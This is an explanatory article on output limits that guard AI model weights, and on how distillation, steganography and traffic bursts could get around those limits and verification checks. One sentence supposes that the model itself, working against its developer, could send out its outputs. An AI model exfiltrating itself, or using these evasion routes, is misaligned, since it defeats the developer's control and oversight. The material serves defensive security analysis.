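# Distillation as a way around output limits that protect AI model weights

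## What are weight theft, output limits and distillation?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its abilities depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the continuations are good. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Weight theft, or weight exfiltration, means moving a copy out of the developer's control.

The weights of a leading model fill a very large file, while the answers it sends to users are short pieces of text. A developer could therefore try to protect the weights by capping the number of bytes that may leave the servers holding them, so that a thief who has broken into those servers would need a long time to get the file out. This cap is called an output limit, though some authors write "upload limit" or "egress limit". It may be weak because it still lets answers through, and anyone who collects a model's answers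 can train another model on them. Engineers call this distillation and have used it for more than a decade, mostly for ordinary commercial reasons.

### Weights and file size

Each weight, also called a parameter, is a single number. Training sets the weights automatically, adjusting each one slightly many times so that the model's predictions improve. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the computer uses them in a series of multiplications and additions to produce each piece of text.

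The number of parameters and the precision (the number of bits used to store each parameter) determine how much storage the weights need.

file size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with one trillion parameters at 8 bits each therefore takes 10¹² bytes, or 1 terabyte (TB). At 16 bits the same model takes 2 TB, and at 4 bits it takes 500 gigabytes. Lowering the precision rounds every weight to a coarser scale, which usually makes the model slightly worse. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research institute RAND observed that 4-bit versions of models perform decently, and it advised defenders to assume that a thief would settle for one.

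One trillion is a round number used for convenience and does not describe any particular product. Developers of closed models generally keep their parameter counts secret, so outsiders rely on estimates. RAND put frontier models in the terabyte range based partly on an outside estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, similarly assumes in a rough calculation that GPT-4 would take up about 1 TB after compression.

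### How a server turns a prompt into tokens

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. As a rule of thumb, three English words make four tokens, and a token is about four characters, or four bytes of plain text. A 750-word answer is therefore about 1,000 tokens, or 4 kilobytes. A 1 TB weight file is as large as 250 million such answers.

When a customer sends a prompt, the server works in two phases, which Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, describe in some detail. It first processes the whole prompt in a single pass. Then it writes the answer one token at a time. At each step the weights yield a score, called a logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the server converts the scores into probabilities:

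pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. Suppose the text so far is "The kettle is" and only three continuations are possible: "boiling" with a logit of 2, "hot" with 1 and "empty" with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At a temperature of 0.5, they are about 87%, 12% and 2%, so the server picks "boiling" more often. The server draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the model produces a stop signal or the answer reaches its maximum length.

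The server needs the weights at every step of this process, but the customer normally receives only the chosen tokens. (Some services also return the tokens' probabilities, which reveal more about the model than the text alone.) A developer can therefore sell the use of a model to millions of people without giving any of them the weights. But the developer cannot cut the servers off from the outside world, because they have to send answers to customers.

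### Why developers guard weights

Much of the case for guarding model weights is that a model costs far more to make than to run. Making the weights takes large amounts of computing power, training data and research skill. Someone who steals them skips all of that and needs only the model's design, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it. In 2024, RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimated that running a model cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens.

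Developers also protect weights for safety reasons. A company that serves a model from its own machines can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but someone who steals the weights can run the model without these controls. When Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tightened its security in May 2025, it said it protects weights because stolen ones could let people use its models without the safeguards against, for example, help with biological or chemical weapons. A developer also cannot recall weights once they leak. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. These reasons for protecting weights do not apply to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download.

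RAND's study also supplied the vocabulary that most later work uses. After interviewing about thirty experts, RAND listed 38 ways to attack a developer and get its weights, and defined five security levels by the attackers a system can probably stop. SL1 covers amateurs, SL2 covers professionals who try easy targets without much effort, and SL3 covers criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. An SL4 system should withstand most standard operations by the world's leading state hacking groups, and an SL5 system should withstand most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. It listed an output limit at SL3 as one of several options for controlling what a developer's own researchers can take away, and at SL4 it wanted hardware to enforce the limit.

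*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same institute, renames the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for weight security, and builds a parallel scale for the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. Output limits depend on the protected file being large, so they can do very little for know-how that can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of someone's screen.

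### The output limit

Stolen emails and source code are small enough to slip out unnoticed among a company's ordinary traffic, but a terabyte of model weights is much harder to hide. Redwood Research's proposal builds on this difference. In its most ambitious version, the developer would cap the total upload from its model servers so low that even an attacker in full control of them could not get the weights out, while customers would still receive their answers as usual. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had put preliminary controls of this kind in place. It expected the rate limits to eventually become tight enough that a thief would find it very difficult to finish before being noticed. However, the limits have to leave room for legitimate output, and a busy service sends out a lot of text. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of a 1 TB model whose servers send out about 1 TB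 a day, so a thief who could somehow use all of that traffic would need only a day. The experts whom RAND consulted disagreed sharply about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful with little loss of service, while others thought them both ineffective and badly damaging to legitimate use.

### Distillation

Suppose a shop uses a large, expensive model to sort incoming emails into orders, complaints and questions, and wants something cheaper. It runs 50,000 old emails through the large model, saves each email with its label, and trains a small model on these pairs until it gives the same labels. The large model is the teacher and the small one is the student. The student can end up sorting emails almost as well as the teacher, although the shop never needed to see the teacher's weights. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named this method distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural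 Network* (2015). They wanted to replace an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged, with one model that would be easier to put into service. They credited Caruana and his collaborators with showing earlier that this could work. When the teacher is a language model, the pairs are prompts and written answers, and the student learns to write what the teacher would have written.

The shop owns or rents both models and does nothing wrong. The same procedure works on someone else's model, and RAND included it in its list of attacks. RAND distinguished distillation from model extraction, in which an attacker tries to calculate the values of the weights from a large number of answers. Researchers have done that for one part of several OpenAI models, the table that links tokens to the model's internal numbers. The experts RAND asked about extracting weights this way gave answers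 ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". Distillation avoids this difficulty because the attacker only needs the new model to behave like the original and doesn't need to recover its weights.

### What a cap on bytes leaves open

An output limit restricts how many bytes leave the servers in a given time, but not what the recipient does with them. A gigabyte of answers uses as much of the allowance as a gigabyte of stolen weights, and the developer has to let the answers out because the service exists to deliver them. Each answer, paired with its prompt, can also be used as a training example. So even if the limit works as intended and no part of the weight file leaves the servers, someone outside might still train a model that does much of what the original does. Whether this can happen in practice depends on how many answers the new model needs for training and how good it must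 be to count as a copy.

The word "copy" covers three different things in this debate.

An identical copy has the same weights as the original, bit for bit, so it can do everything the original can, including things nobody has thought to test. (Its answers may still differ occasionally. Rinberg and colleagues point out that even the same model, given the same prompt and random seed, can produce slightly different text, because computers round sums differently depending on the order in which they add the numbers.) To obtain an identical copy of the one-trillion-parameter model at 8 bits, a thief has to get the equivalent of the full 1 TB past the cap.

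A compressed copy also comes from the original weights, but in a smaller file. The compression ratio is the compressed size divided by the original size. Rounding each weight from 8 bits to 4 gives a ratio of 0.5, and rounding from 16 bits to 4 gives 0.25. Some compression methods let the thief restore the exact weights, while rounding permanently loses detail. In either case, the thief still has to move a file whose size depends on the size of the model, so an output limit still slows the theft, though by less than it would for the uncompressed file.

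A functional copy has different weights from the original but matches its performance on a stated range of tasks to a stated degree. A student that scores within two points of its teacher on a set of programming tests may be far behind on medical questions, so calling it "a copy of the model" without naming the tests tells the reader almost nothing. A functional copy may also have a different design or a fraction of the parameters. Its makers usually start with a base model, which has already learned from a large amount of general text, and use the teacher's answers to add the skills they want. If somebody else has published the base model, its terabytes of weights never pass through the protected servers.

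These categories can overlap. In a post, Redwood Research considered an intruder who uses the developer's own machines to distil the model into a smaller one and then smuggles out the smaller model's weights. That model would be a functional copy, but its weights would still be subject to the output limit, like any other file. Redwood Research judged this hard to do unnoticed, because the training would occupy many of the developer's processors for some time, and not clearly easier than training a model elsewhere.

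The more direct route is to send out the teacher's answers and train the student elsewhere. The sender could be a customer who buys the answers, an intruder who has taken over the servers, or the model itself, if it worked against its developer. In each case, the teacher's file size no longer determines how long the process takes. Stealing the weights of a model ten times as large through the same output cap would take ten times as long, but a student would not necessarily need ten times as many answers to learn from that model.

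## How do output limits protect weights, and how tight can they be?

How long an output limit delays a thief who has broken into the model servers depends on the size of the weight file, the size of the cap, and how much of the permitted traffic the thief can use:

time to steal = weight size ÷ (cap × share of traffic the thief controls)

The 1 TB model's servers send out 1 TB of text a day. If the cap is set at that level, a thief who controls all of the traffic needs one day to steal the weights. A thief who controls a tenth of the traffic needs 10 days, and one who controls a hundredth needs 100. "Weight size" here means the size of the file the thief sends, after any compression.

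A developer can make the theft take longer by lowering the output cap or by reducing the share of traffic that a thief can use. To lower the cap, the developer must first shrink the legitimate traffic.

### Greenblatt's two data centres

Ryan Greenblatt worked out a detailed design in Redwood Research's 2024 post. He divides the service between an inner data centre, which holds the weights of the strong model, and an outer one, which deals with customers. Both also hold a copy of a weaker model that the developer has trained to imitate the strong one. The outer data centre has an ordinary internet connection, so the weaker model should be one the developer could afford to lose, such as an open-weight model or an old product. A query then goes through four steps:

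1. The outer data centre receives the prompt, gives it an ID number and sends both inwards. If the answer will involve random sampling, it also sends a seed, the number that fixes the random draws.
2. The strong model writes the answer.
3. The inner data centre compresses the answer with the help of the weaker model's predictions and sends the result, with the ID, out through a capped cable.
4. The outer data centre uses its own copy of the weaker model to restore the full answer and passes it to the customer.

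Prompts only travel inwards, so they don't count against the cap. This helps a good deal if, as Greenblatt expects, models read far more tokens than they write. When a model drafts several answers and picks the best, only the chosen one has to leave, and reasoning that customers don't see can also stay inside. Researchers who generate huge amounts of text could work in a third data centre next to the inner one, with its own limit on what goes out.

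If a token compresses to a tenth of a bit, ten tokens of an answer take up one bit, so a 16-bit ID on each ten-token message would be 16 times the size of its contents. Greenblatt suggests sending 128 answers together, ten tokens of each at a time, under one short ID.

The cap would be physical. Greenblatt imagines a building with thick walls and a single entrance, where guards search staff on their way out and the outgoing cable cannot carry data faster than a set rate. Several independent devices would count the bytes, some made by a separate manufacturing process in case the usual hardware contains a back door. He thinks a committed company could do this because counting bytes is so simple. The developer would also have to stop a thief from signalling in other ways, for example through the timing of messages.

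A thief inside this system would struggle to use the whole cap. They could invent fake customers, but a large volume of fake traffic is hard to hide for long. They could instead hide pieces of the weights in answers to real customers, who may notice if the answers become strange or poor. Greenblatt adds that the developer can regularly shuffle the order of the model's internal units without changing its behaviour, so that pieces copied on different days take extra work to fit together.

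Greenblatt put the chance at about 25% that a developer could use the scheme relatively cheaply to guarantee that nobody gets the weights out without defeating the building's physical security. He gave about 60% to the weaker claim that serious effort on compression and upload restrictions makes a useful line of defence, even without a strong guarantee. These are one person's guesses, and he wrote that he was not a security expert and that much depends on traffic figures which only the AI companies have.

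### How much text has to leave

The strong guarantee requires a model's total output over its service life to be smaller than its weight file. Greenblatt thought this possible for a developer's best model because, if customers generated vastly more tokens with the model than the developer had used to train it, the developer would have done better to spend more on training. Chinchilla scaling, a common rule for training, uses about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, so the number of tokens generated might be within a few orders of magnitude of the number of parameters.

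Suppose customers generate as many tokens as the model was trained on, or 20 per parameter. As plain text, that is about 80 bytes per parameter, while each parameter stored at 8 bits takes up one byte. The output is then about 80 times too large for the guarantee to hold. If the output compresses to 0.1 bits per token, Greenblatt's optimistic figure, it takes up only a quarter of a byte per parameter, and the guarantee holds. The strong version of the scheme therefore depends almost entirely on how well answers compress.

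Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research compares the size of a then hypothetical GPT-6's weights with the size of its output. He assumed that GPT-4's weights take up 1 TB and that each generation is ten times larger, which gives 100 TB for GPT-6. If the model wrote a 100,000-token book for every person on Earth, it would produce 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens. At 0.1 bits per token, that is about 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights. Greenblatt also extrapolated from a public remark by OpenAI's chief executive about daily output, and estimated 2 × 10¹⁴ tokens over six months.

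Greenblatt later found the strategy somewhat less compelling because developers, particularly OpenAI, had started to favour smaller models. Models that reason at length before answering are expensive to run, so smaller ones are more attractive. He guessed, with very low confidence, that OpenAI's o1-mini had about 100 billion parameters. At 8 bits per parameter, that is 100 GB, which a thief with full use of a 1 TB daily cap could take in under two and a half hours. He thought this weakened his argument less than it seems to, because customers usually receive only the answer, not the reasoning. Some leading models are also large. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, for example, discussed securing multi-terabyte weights.

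### Arithmetic coding

The compression in step 3 uses arithmetic coding, a standard technique that turns a whole message into a single number between 0 and 1. The number has few digits when the message is easy to predict.

Suppose the text so far is again "The kettle is", and the weaker model gives "boiling" a probability of 67%, "hot" 24% and "empty" 9%. The encoder divides the line from 0 to 1 in these proportions, so "boiling" gets the stretch from 0 to 0.67, "hot" gets 0.67 to 0.91, and "empty" gets the rest. If the strong model wrote "hot", the encoder keeps only the stretch from 0.67 to 0.91 and divides it again for the next token. Suppose the weaker model now gives "today" a probability of 50%, "now" 30% and a full stop 20%. If the strong model wrote "now", the encoder keeps the stretch from 0.79 to about 0.86.

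Any number in that last stretch identifies the message. In binary, 0.1101 is 0.8125, which falls inside it, so the encoder sends the four bits 1101, compared with 56 bits for "hot now" as plain text. The receiver runs the same weaker model, draws the same divisions, and has to know that the message is two tokens long. It recovers both words because 0.8125 lies in the stretch for "hot" and, within that, in the part for "now".

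For a longer message, the number of bits is close to

bits ≈ Σᵢ −log₂ q(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where q is the probability the weaker model gave to the token that actually came next. A token it expected with 99% probability costs about 0.015 bits, and one it expected with 1% probability costs 6.6. The weaker model therefore never has to write a good answer itself. It only has to find the strong model's answer unsurprising. The shared seed can help here as well, because part of what makes an answer unpredictable is the random draw, and both sides can reproduce that.

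Fabien Roger ran a small test for Redwood Research's post. He trained a larger model on instructions and answers, then trained a smaller one to imitate it. He measured how well the smaller model predicted the larger one's answers to new instructions, which were sampled without randomness. Using these predictions, the answers could be compressed to less than 1 bit per token, and larger pairs of models needed fewer bits. But Greenblatt thought 0.1 bits per token was unlikely unless the developer also trained the strong model to write text the weaker one can predict.

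### How far answers compress in practice

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested this on a much larger scale, with real conversations between people and chatbots. They sorted the conversations by topic and used Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, to predict the text. The model alone gave a compression ratio of 0.18. They then trained ten adapters, small sets of extra weights that specialise a model in one kind of text, for topics such as programming, fiction and translation. With the right adapter, the ratio fell to 0.09. Fiction compressed best, at 0.05, and general chat worst, at 0.11.

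Choosing the adapter was easy because even one for the wrong topic lowered the ratio to about 0.13. A program that saw only the prompt picked the right adapter just over half the time, and the average ratio was still 0.10. On a second collection of chats, the ratio fell from 0.17 to 0.10, while ordinary compression programs reached only 0.36 to 0.49.

The effect on the 1 TB example looks like this, if the developer lowers the cap to match the compressed traffic exactly:

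| How answers leave the servers | Traffic per day | Time to steal 1 TB with the whole cap | With a tenth of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 1,000 GB | 1 day | 10 days |
| Coded with Mistral-7B (ratio 0.18) | 180 GB | 5.6 days | 56 days |
| Coded with the right adapter (ratio 0.09) | 90 GB | 11 days | 111 days |

The 90 GB figure may be too high. Rinberg and colleagues calculated their compression ratios against the tokens' ID numbers, which take about 15 bits each, whereas plain text takes about 32 bits per token. At their result of roughly 1.4 bits per token, 1 TB of text would compress to about 43 GB, and the theft would take 23 days. But they also state that the ratio stays near 0.09 whichever way they measure it, which gives 90 GB. These two results can't both be right at four bytes per token, so 90 GB is the more cautious figure to plan with.

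Either way, the results are well above Greenblatt's 0.1 bits. At 1.4 bits per token, his eight billion books would come to about 140 TB, more than the 100 TB of weights, although his second estimate of GPT-6's output would come to only about 35 TB. The compressed output of the service that writes 1 TB of text a day would exceed the size of its 1 TB model within a month, so the strong guarantee would need something better than this kind of compression.

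Gains are easier if the customer doesn't need the exact words. On competition mathematics problems, asking the strong model to rewrite its solution as briefly as possible cut the ratio from 0.073 to 0.039. Each character of the shorter text was harder to predict, but the text was so much shorter that the total still nearly halved.

In practice, every version of the scheme is hard to run reliably because the two sides must compute exactly the same probabilities. If two machines round their sums slightly differently, a boundary moves, and the receiver may pick the wrong word and then get everything after it wrong. Researchers have ways to contain these errors, but Rinberg and colleagues call reliable decoding across different machines an open problem.

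### Sending only yes or no

The same study also tested a far more drastic method, modelled on the game Twenty Questions. It used two models from Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, the small Haiku and the large Opus. Haiku tries to solve a problem, then writes ten yes/no questions about its own solution, such as whether a certain step is correct. Opus answers them, and Haiku revises its solution. Only the ten answers have to leave the protected servers, at one bit each. The questions don't need to be sent, because the inner data centre can run its own copy of Haiku and generate the same ones.

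Rinberg and colleagues measured how often this let Haiku solve problems that it had got wrong and a larger model had got right. Haiku solved between 23% and 72% of these problems on the easier tests, which were mostly school and competition mathematics, and between 7% and 38% on the harder tests. Replacing a full answer with ten bits gives a compression ratio between 0.0006 and 0.004.

If ten bits were always enough for an answer, the 250 million answers in a terabyte of text would come to about 0.3 GB a day, and stealing 1 TB through a cap that low would take almost nine years. But when ten bits are not enough, the answer has to be sent in a fuller form. If just one answer in ten fell back on arithmetic coding at the 90 GB rate, the traffic would rise to about 9 GB a day and the theft would take about 108 days. How low the cap could be set would therefore depend on how often ten bits fail,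 which at present is often.

The recovery rates also overstate how much Opus contributed. Haiku did nearly as well when the researchers ran the same procedure but had it answer its own questions. On the grade-school mathematics problems, it recovered 19% alone and 23% with Opus's help. On a set of short programming tasks, the figures were 36% and 38%, and on a set of competition problems Haiku did slightly better alone. Much of the gain apparently came from making Haiku check its work. The top figure of 72% rests on only 12 problems. In the main tests, Opus also had the correct solution, which it wouldn't have in a real service.

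Haiku's questions seem to be the weak point. On the programming tasks, Haiku often asked about side issues, such as whether to add type hints, and missed the bug. When Opus wrote the questions as well, recovery on those tasks rose to 52%, but Opus's questions would have to leave the servers. Asking 100 questions instead of ten helped little. Nobody has yet tested the method on open-ended work such as writing or advice, which has no single correct answer to recover.

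### Checking answers for hidden data

Inference verification reduces the share of traffic that a thief can use, without changing the cap. Rinberg and colleagues proposed it in their 2025 study to counter a thief who controls the model servers and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, a practice called steganography. For instance, where the model might reasonably write either "big" or "large", the thief can use one word to represent 0 and the other to represent 1.

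A seed removes most of that freedom. With the same weights, prompt and seed, the model's random draws come out the same, so an honest server could have produced only one token at nearly every position. A trusted system logs each prompt and answer along with the seed. A separate verification server picks some of them at random and runs the model over the prompt and finished answer in a single pass, which takes several times less compute than generating the answer again. At each position, it recreates the random draw, estimates how likely an honest server would have been to choose the recorded token, and flags the token if it is too unlikely.

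The verifier has to tolerate small differences, because rounding errors occasionally tip the choice from one token to another. In the experiments, this left more than one acceptable token at about 2% of positions. A thief can use only these positions without risking a flag. If the verifier would accept |Aₜ| different tokens at position t, then the hidden message in an answer can contain at most

Σₜ log₂ |Aₜ| bits

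If verification accepts only one token at a given position, no data can be hidden there, and if it accepts two, at most 1 bit can be. This limit applies to any method of hiding data, including methods nobody has invented yet. Because verification accepts whatever the model actually generated, it would not flag a customer collecting answers for distillation.

The researchers tested the method on four open-weight models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chats and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they report that a thief avoiding flags could use less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity. If a 1 TB model sends out 1 TB a day, the thief could take at most 5 GB a day, so the theft would take more than 200 days instead of one. They give the false alarm rate as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. At a busy service, that difference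 would greatly affect how many alarms staff have to investigate.

Checking a small sample of messages can be enough to find hidden data. If 1% of messages carry it, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. Investigators would want more evidence than that, and a sample of about 12,500 would very probably include 100 such messages.

The 200-day figure assumes that the thief cannot reach the verification server or the logs, and that there are no side channels such as message timing. The thief must also be unable to predict which answers the server will check or to choose the seeds, since choosing the seeds would let the thief steer the answers while every token still looked legitimate. The tests covered plain token-by-token generation, but many commercial services use faster methods that may make more tokens acceptable. Rinberg and colleagues also acknowledge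 that a determined thief might find prompts that allow an unusually large choice of tokens.

The gains from verification and compression can't be multiplied together to get a delay of several years, because verification limits the hidden bits per token and compressing an answer doesn't reduce the number of tokens in it. A thief who stays below the verifier's threshold gets up to 5 GB a day whether the cap is 1,000 GB or 90 GB. The lower cap matters against a thief who doesn't care about getting caught.

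### A thief in a hurry

Detection comes too late if a thief can send out all the weights before anyone reacts. Rinberg and colleagues describe a case in which a thief controls 10,000 servers and each one sends out a ten-thousandth of the weights. For a 1 TB model, that is only 100 MB per server, which might take seconds. A verification server that checks samples afterwards would find plenty of evidence but would not prevent the theft.

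This objection fails if the cap covers all the servers together. A separate limit on each of the 10,000 machines could let the burst through, but if they share a cable that carries 1 TB a day, the theft would take at least a day. To finish that quickly, the thief would have to use the cable's entire capacity, so no customer would receive an answer, and the operators could hardly miss that. If the thief uses less to keep the service running, the theft takes longer. The developer then has to notice the theft and cut the connection before it is complete, which is a much easier requirement to meet than Greenblatt's strong guarantee.

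The weakness in this reply is that the cap has to leave spare capacity, because a cap set at the daily average would cut off customers at busy times. If the busiest hour carries three times the average and the cable allows that rate around the clock, a thief could move 1 TB in eight hours. A second limit on the daily total would remove most of this spare capacity. Running the model in several data centres creates a similar problem, because a thief can take a different piece of the weights from each, up to the combined total of their caps.

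### What is in use

The output limit that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 works mainly by giving the company time to detect attacks. When unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft, its security systems can block the traffic. The limit was one of more than 100 security controls introduced for Claude Opus 4, primarily against sophisticated non-state attackers. To set limits, Anthropic had to work out what data was leaving its internal systems and why, and it found that this also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

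Anthropic employees also co-wrote both the verification study and the compression study, so the company is evidently interested in tighter limits. But its announcement did not state the cap, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft from its servers would take.

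## How does training on outputs copy a model, and what does the copy lack?

Even a very tight output cap lets through answers that a student model can learn from. The student starts with its own weights, and training brings its predictions closer to something the teacher produced. How much the student learns depends partly on what the teacher supplies, which can be full probabilities, finished answers, written-out reasoning or grades.

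### Matching the teacher's probabilities

For the text "The kettle is", the model in the earlier example gave "boiling" 67%, "hot" 24% and "empty" 9%. Suppose that model is the teacher and the student gives them 40%, 40% and 20%. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

KL = Σₐ p(a) × ln(p(a) ÷ q(a))

Here p(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, q(a) is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. In this case the divergence is about 0.15. It reaches zero only if the student gives every token the same probability as the teacher. Training lowers the average divergence over all positions in a large amount of text.

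Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues trained their students this way in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025). Engineers sometimes raise the temperature of both models during training so that unlikely tokens count for more, but Busbridge and colleagues got their best students at a temperature of 1.

Training a student model on the teacher's scores requires a score for every token in the teacher's vocabulary at every position, and is simplest if both models use the same vocabulary. An ordinary customer can't normally get all these scores. An intruder on the servers could collect them, but they take up far more space than the text, so an output limit would slow down stealing the scores much more than stealing the text.

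### Training on answers

A customer who receives only text can still train on the tokens that the teacher happened to choose. If the teacher chose token x, the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) at that position is

loss = −ln q(x)

If the teacher writes "boiling", the student above has a loss of 0.92, and training raises its probability for "boiling". Another time the teacher might write "hot", and training would raise the probability for "hot" instead. Averaged over many draws, this loss equals the KL divergence plus a constant that doesn't depend on the student, so both methods train toward the same student. But a single draw carries much less information than the full probabilities, and the same text rarely comes up twice. A copier can make up for this by collecting more answers and throwing away the bad ones.

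*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) compared the two methods on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. With one set of training prompts, both raised the students' average score from 26.3% to 31.1%. With another set, sampled answers raised it slightly more, by 3.2 points against 1.9. Guessing gives about 25%, so these students knew very little of the material before or after training. We can't tell from this result which method would make the better copy of a strong model.

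### Training on reasoning traces

Training uses the same loss function when the text also includes the teacher's reasoning trace, the step-by-step text it writes before the final answer. The answer to a hard problem may be a single number, from which the student can learn almost nothing about how to solve the problem. A trace breaks the solution into steps, and the student can learn to predict each step from the earlier ones.

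*The Distillation Game* (2026) measured the difference with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, as the student and three commercial models as teachers: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the student scored 0.8% before training, 3.4% after training on questions and answers alone, and 52% to 55% after training on traces. On the harder MATH problems, the figures were 1%, 11% and 12% to 16%. Traces therefore helped far more with the easier problems. Part of the jump on GSM8K probably came from learning to set out answers in the format the test expects, because a model of this size can normally solve far more than 1% of school problems.

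*DistillGuard* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter student on answers from a 14-billion-parameter teacher in the same Qwen family. Removing the reasoning from the teacher's answers cut the effectiveness of distillation on a maths test to 46% of its usual level, but made almost no difference on the other two tests. The reasoning seems to matter most where the final answer shows little of the method.

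Many services hide the model's raw reasoning and return a summary or only the answer. In *The Distillation Game*, summaries taught the student less than full traces but still helped. Customers can also ask the model for an explanation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. Anthropic traced these prompts to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The explanation may not match the reasoning the model actually used, but a student can still train on it.

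### Grading the student's own attempts

The teacher can also judge the student's work. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on DeepSeek's reasoning model, gives one way to turn scores into training. The student writes several answers to the same question, each answer gets a score rᵢ, and the training program calculates how much better or worse it is than the rest:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the scores) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

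If four answers score 9, 6, 6 and 3, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training then makes the first answer more likely and the last one less likely. DeepSeek scored maths answers with fixed rules, but a copier can use the teacher's grades instead. Anthropic reports that the accounts it traced to DeepSeek used Claude this way.

A grade can be as short as one token and, unlike a collection of the teacher's answers, it addresses the student's own mistakes. But if all the student's attempts are equally bad, every result is zero and the student learns nothing, so the method needs a student that already succeeds some of the time.

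| Training signal | What the teacher supplies | Can an ordinary customer get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Full probabilities | A score for every token in the vocabulary at every position | Rarely, and usually only for a few likely tokens |
| Answers | Finished text | Yes |
| Reasoning traces | The text before the final answer | Sometimes in full, often only as a summary or an explanation on request |
| Grades | A score for each attempt by the student | Yes, by asking for one |

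The last column covers what is technically possible. A developer's terms of service may still forbid using the output to train another model.

### Style without ability: the 2023 imitation study

In early 2023 several groups trained open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, the "students", on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, mostly from the web. About 70 crowd workers, who did not know which model had written each answer, rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

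Standard tests showed almost none of this improvement. The students did no better than their base models on factual knowledge, programming and problem solving, and sometimes did worse, even when trained on more conversations. They had learned ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy layout. When asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, the best student gave an answer that looked just like ChatGPT's but was completely wrong. Crowd workers without specialist knowledge could easily miss such errors.

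Using a larger base model improved the students much more than training them on extra conversations. Imitation also worked on a narrow task. After training on about 6,000 generated questions and answers about facts from Wikipedia, the students came close to ChatGPT on questions of that type. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that copying ChatGPT broadly would take a far larger and more varied collection of answers, or a better base model.

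The study is weak evidence that broad copying would fail today, because copiers now have much better base models and reasoning traces give a student model more to learn from than ordinary chats do. Its warning against judging copies by how they sound still applies.

### DeepSeek-R1's distilled models

In January 2025, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and six smaller models distilled from it. DeepSeek owned R1, so this was not theft, but it trained the smaller models on text, which an outsider could also collect. *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025), citing the model card, reports that DeepSeek used 800,000 curated examples. *AI-assisted annotations*, a set of online reading notes, lists the base models and says DeepSeek selected the examples by rejection sampling, which means generating many answers and keeping those that pass a check.

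DeepSeek published the students' scores, in percent, on two sets of competition maths problems (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), on GPQA Diamond, and on the programming test LiveCodeBench:

| Student's base model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
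| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| *R1, the teacher* | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter student came within 3 points of R1 on MATH-500 and within 10 on the other three. It also beat o1-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI sold at the time, on all four tests. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model of the same size from the makers of Qwen, scored 44.0 on AIME and 41.9 on LiveCodeBench.

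How close a copy looks depends greatly on the test. The smallest student was 13 points behind R1 on MATH-500 but 49 points behind on LiveCodeBench. Even a weak student appears close to its teacher on a test where most models score near the maximum.

DeepSeek's table doesn't include the base models' scores, so it doesn't show how much each student gained from R1. The two smallest students, for example, started from Qwen models already specialised for maths.

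### How size and data limit the student

Busbridge and colleagues studied these limits by training models of between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They found that a student's loss on ordinary text follows a formula of this form:

L_S = L_T + g × (A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β)^γ

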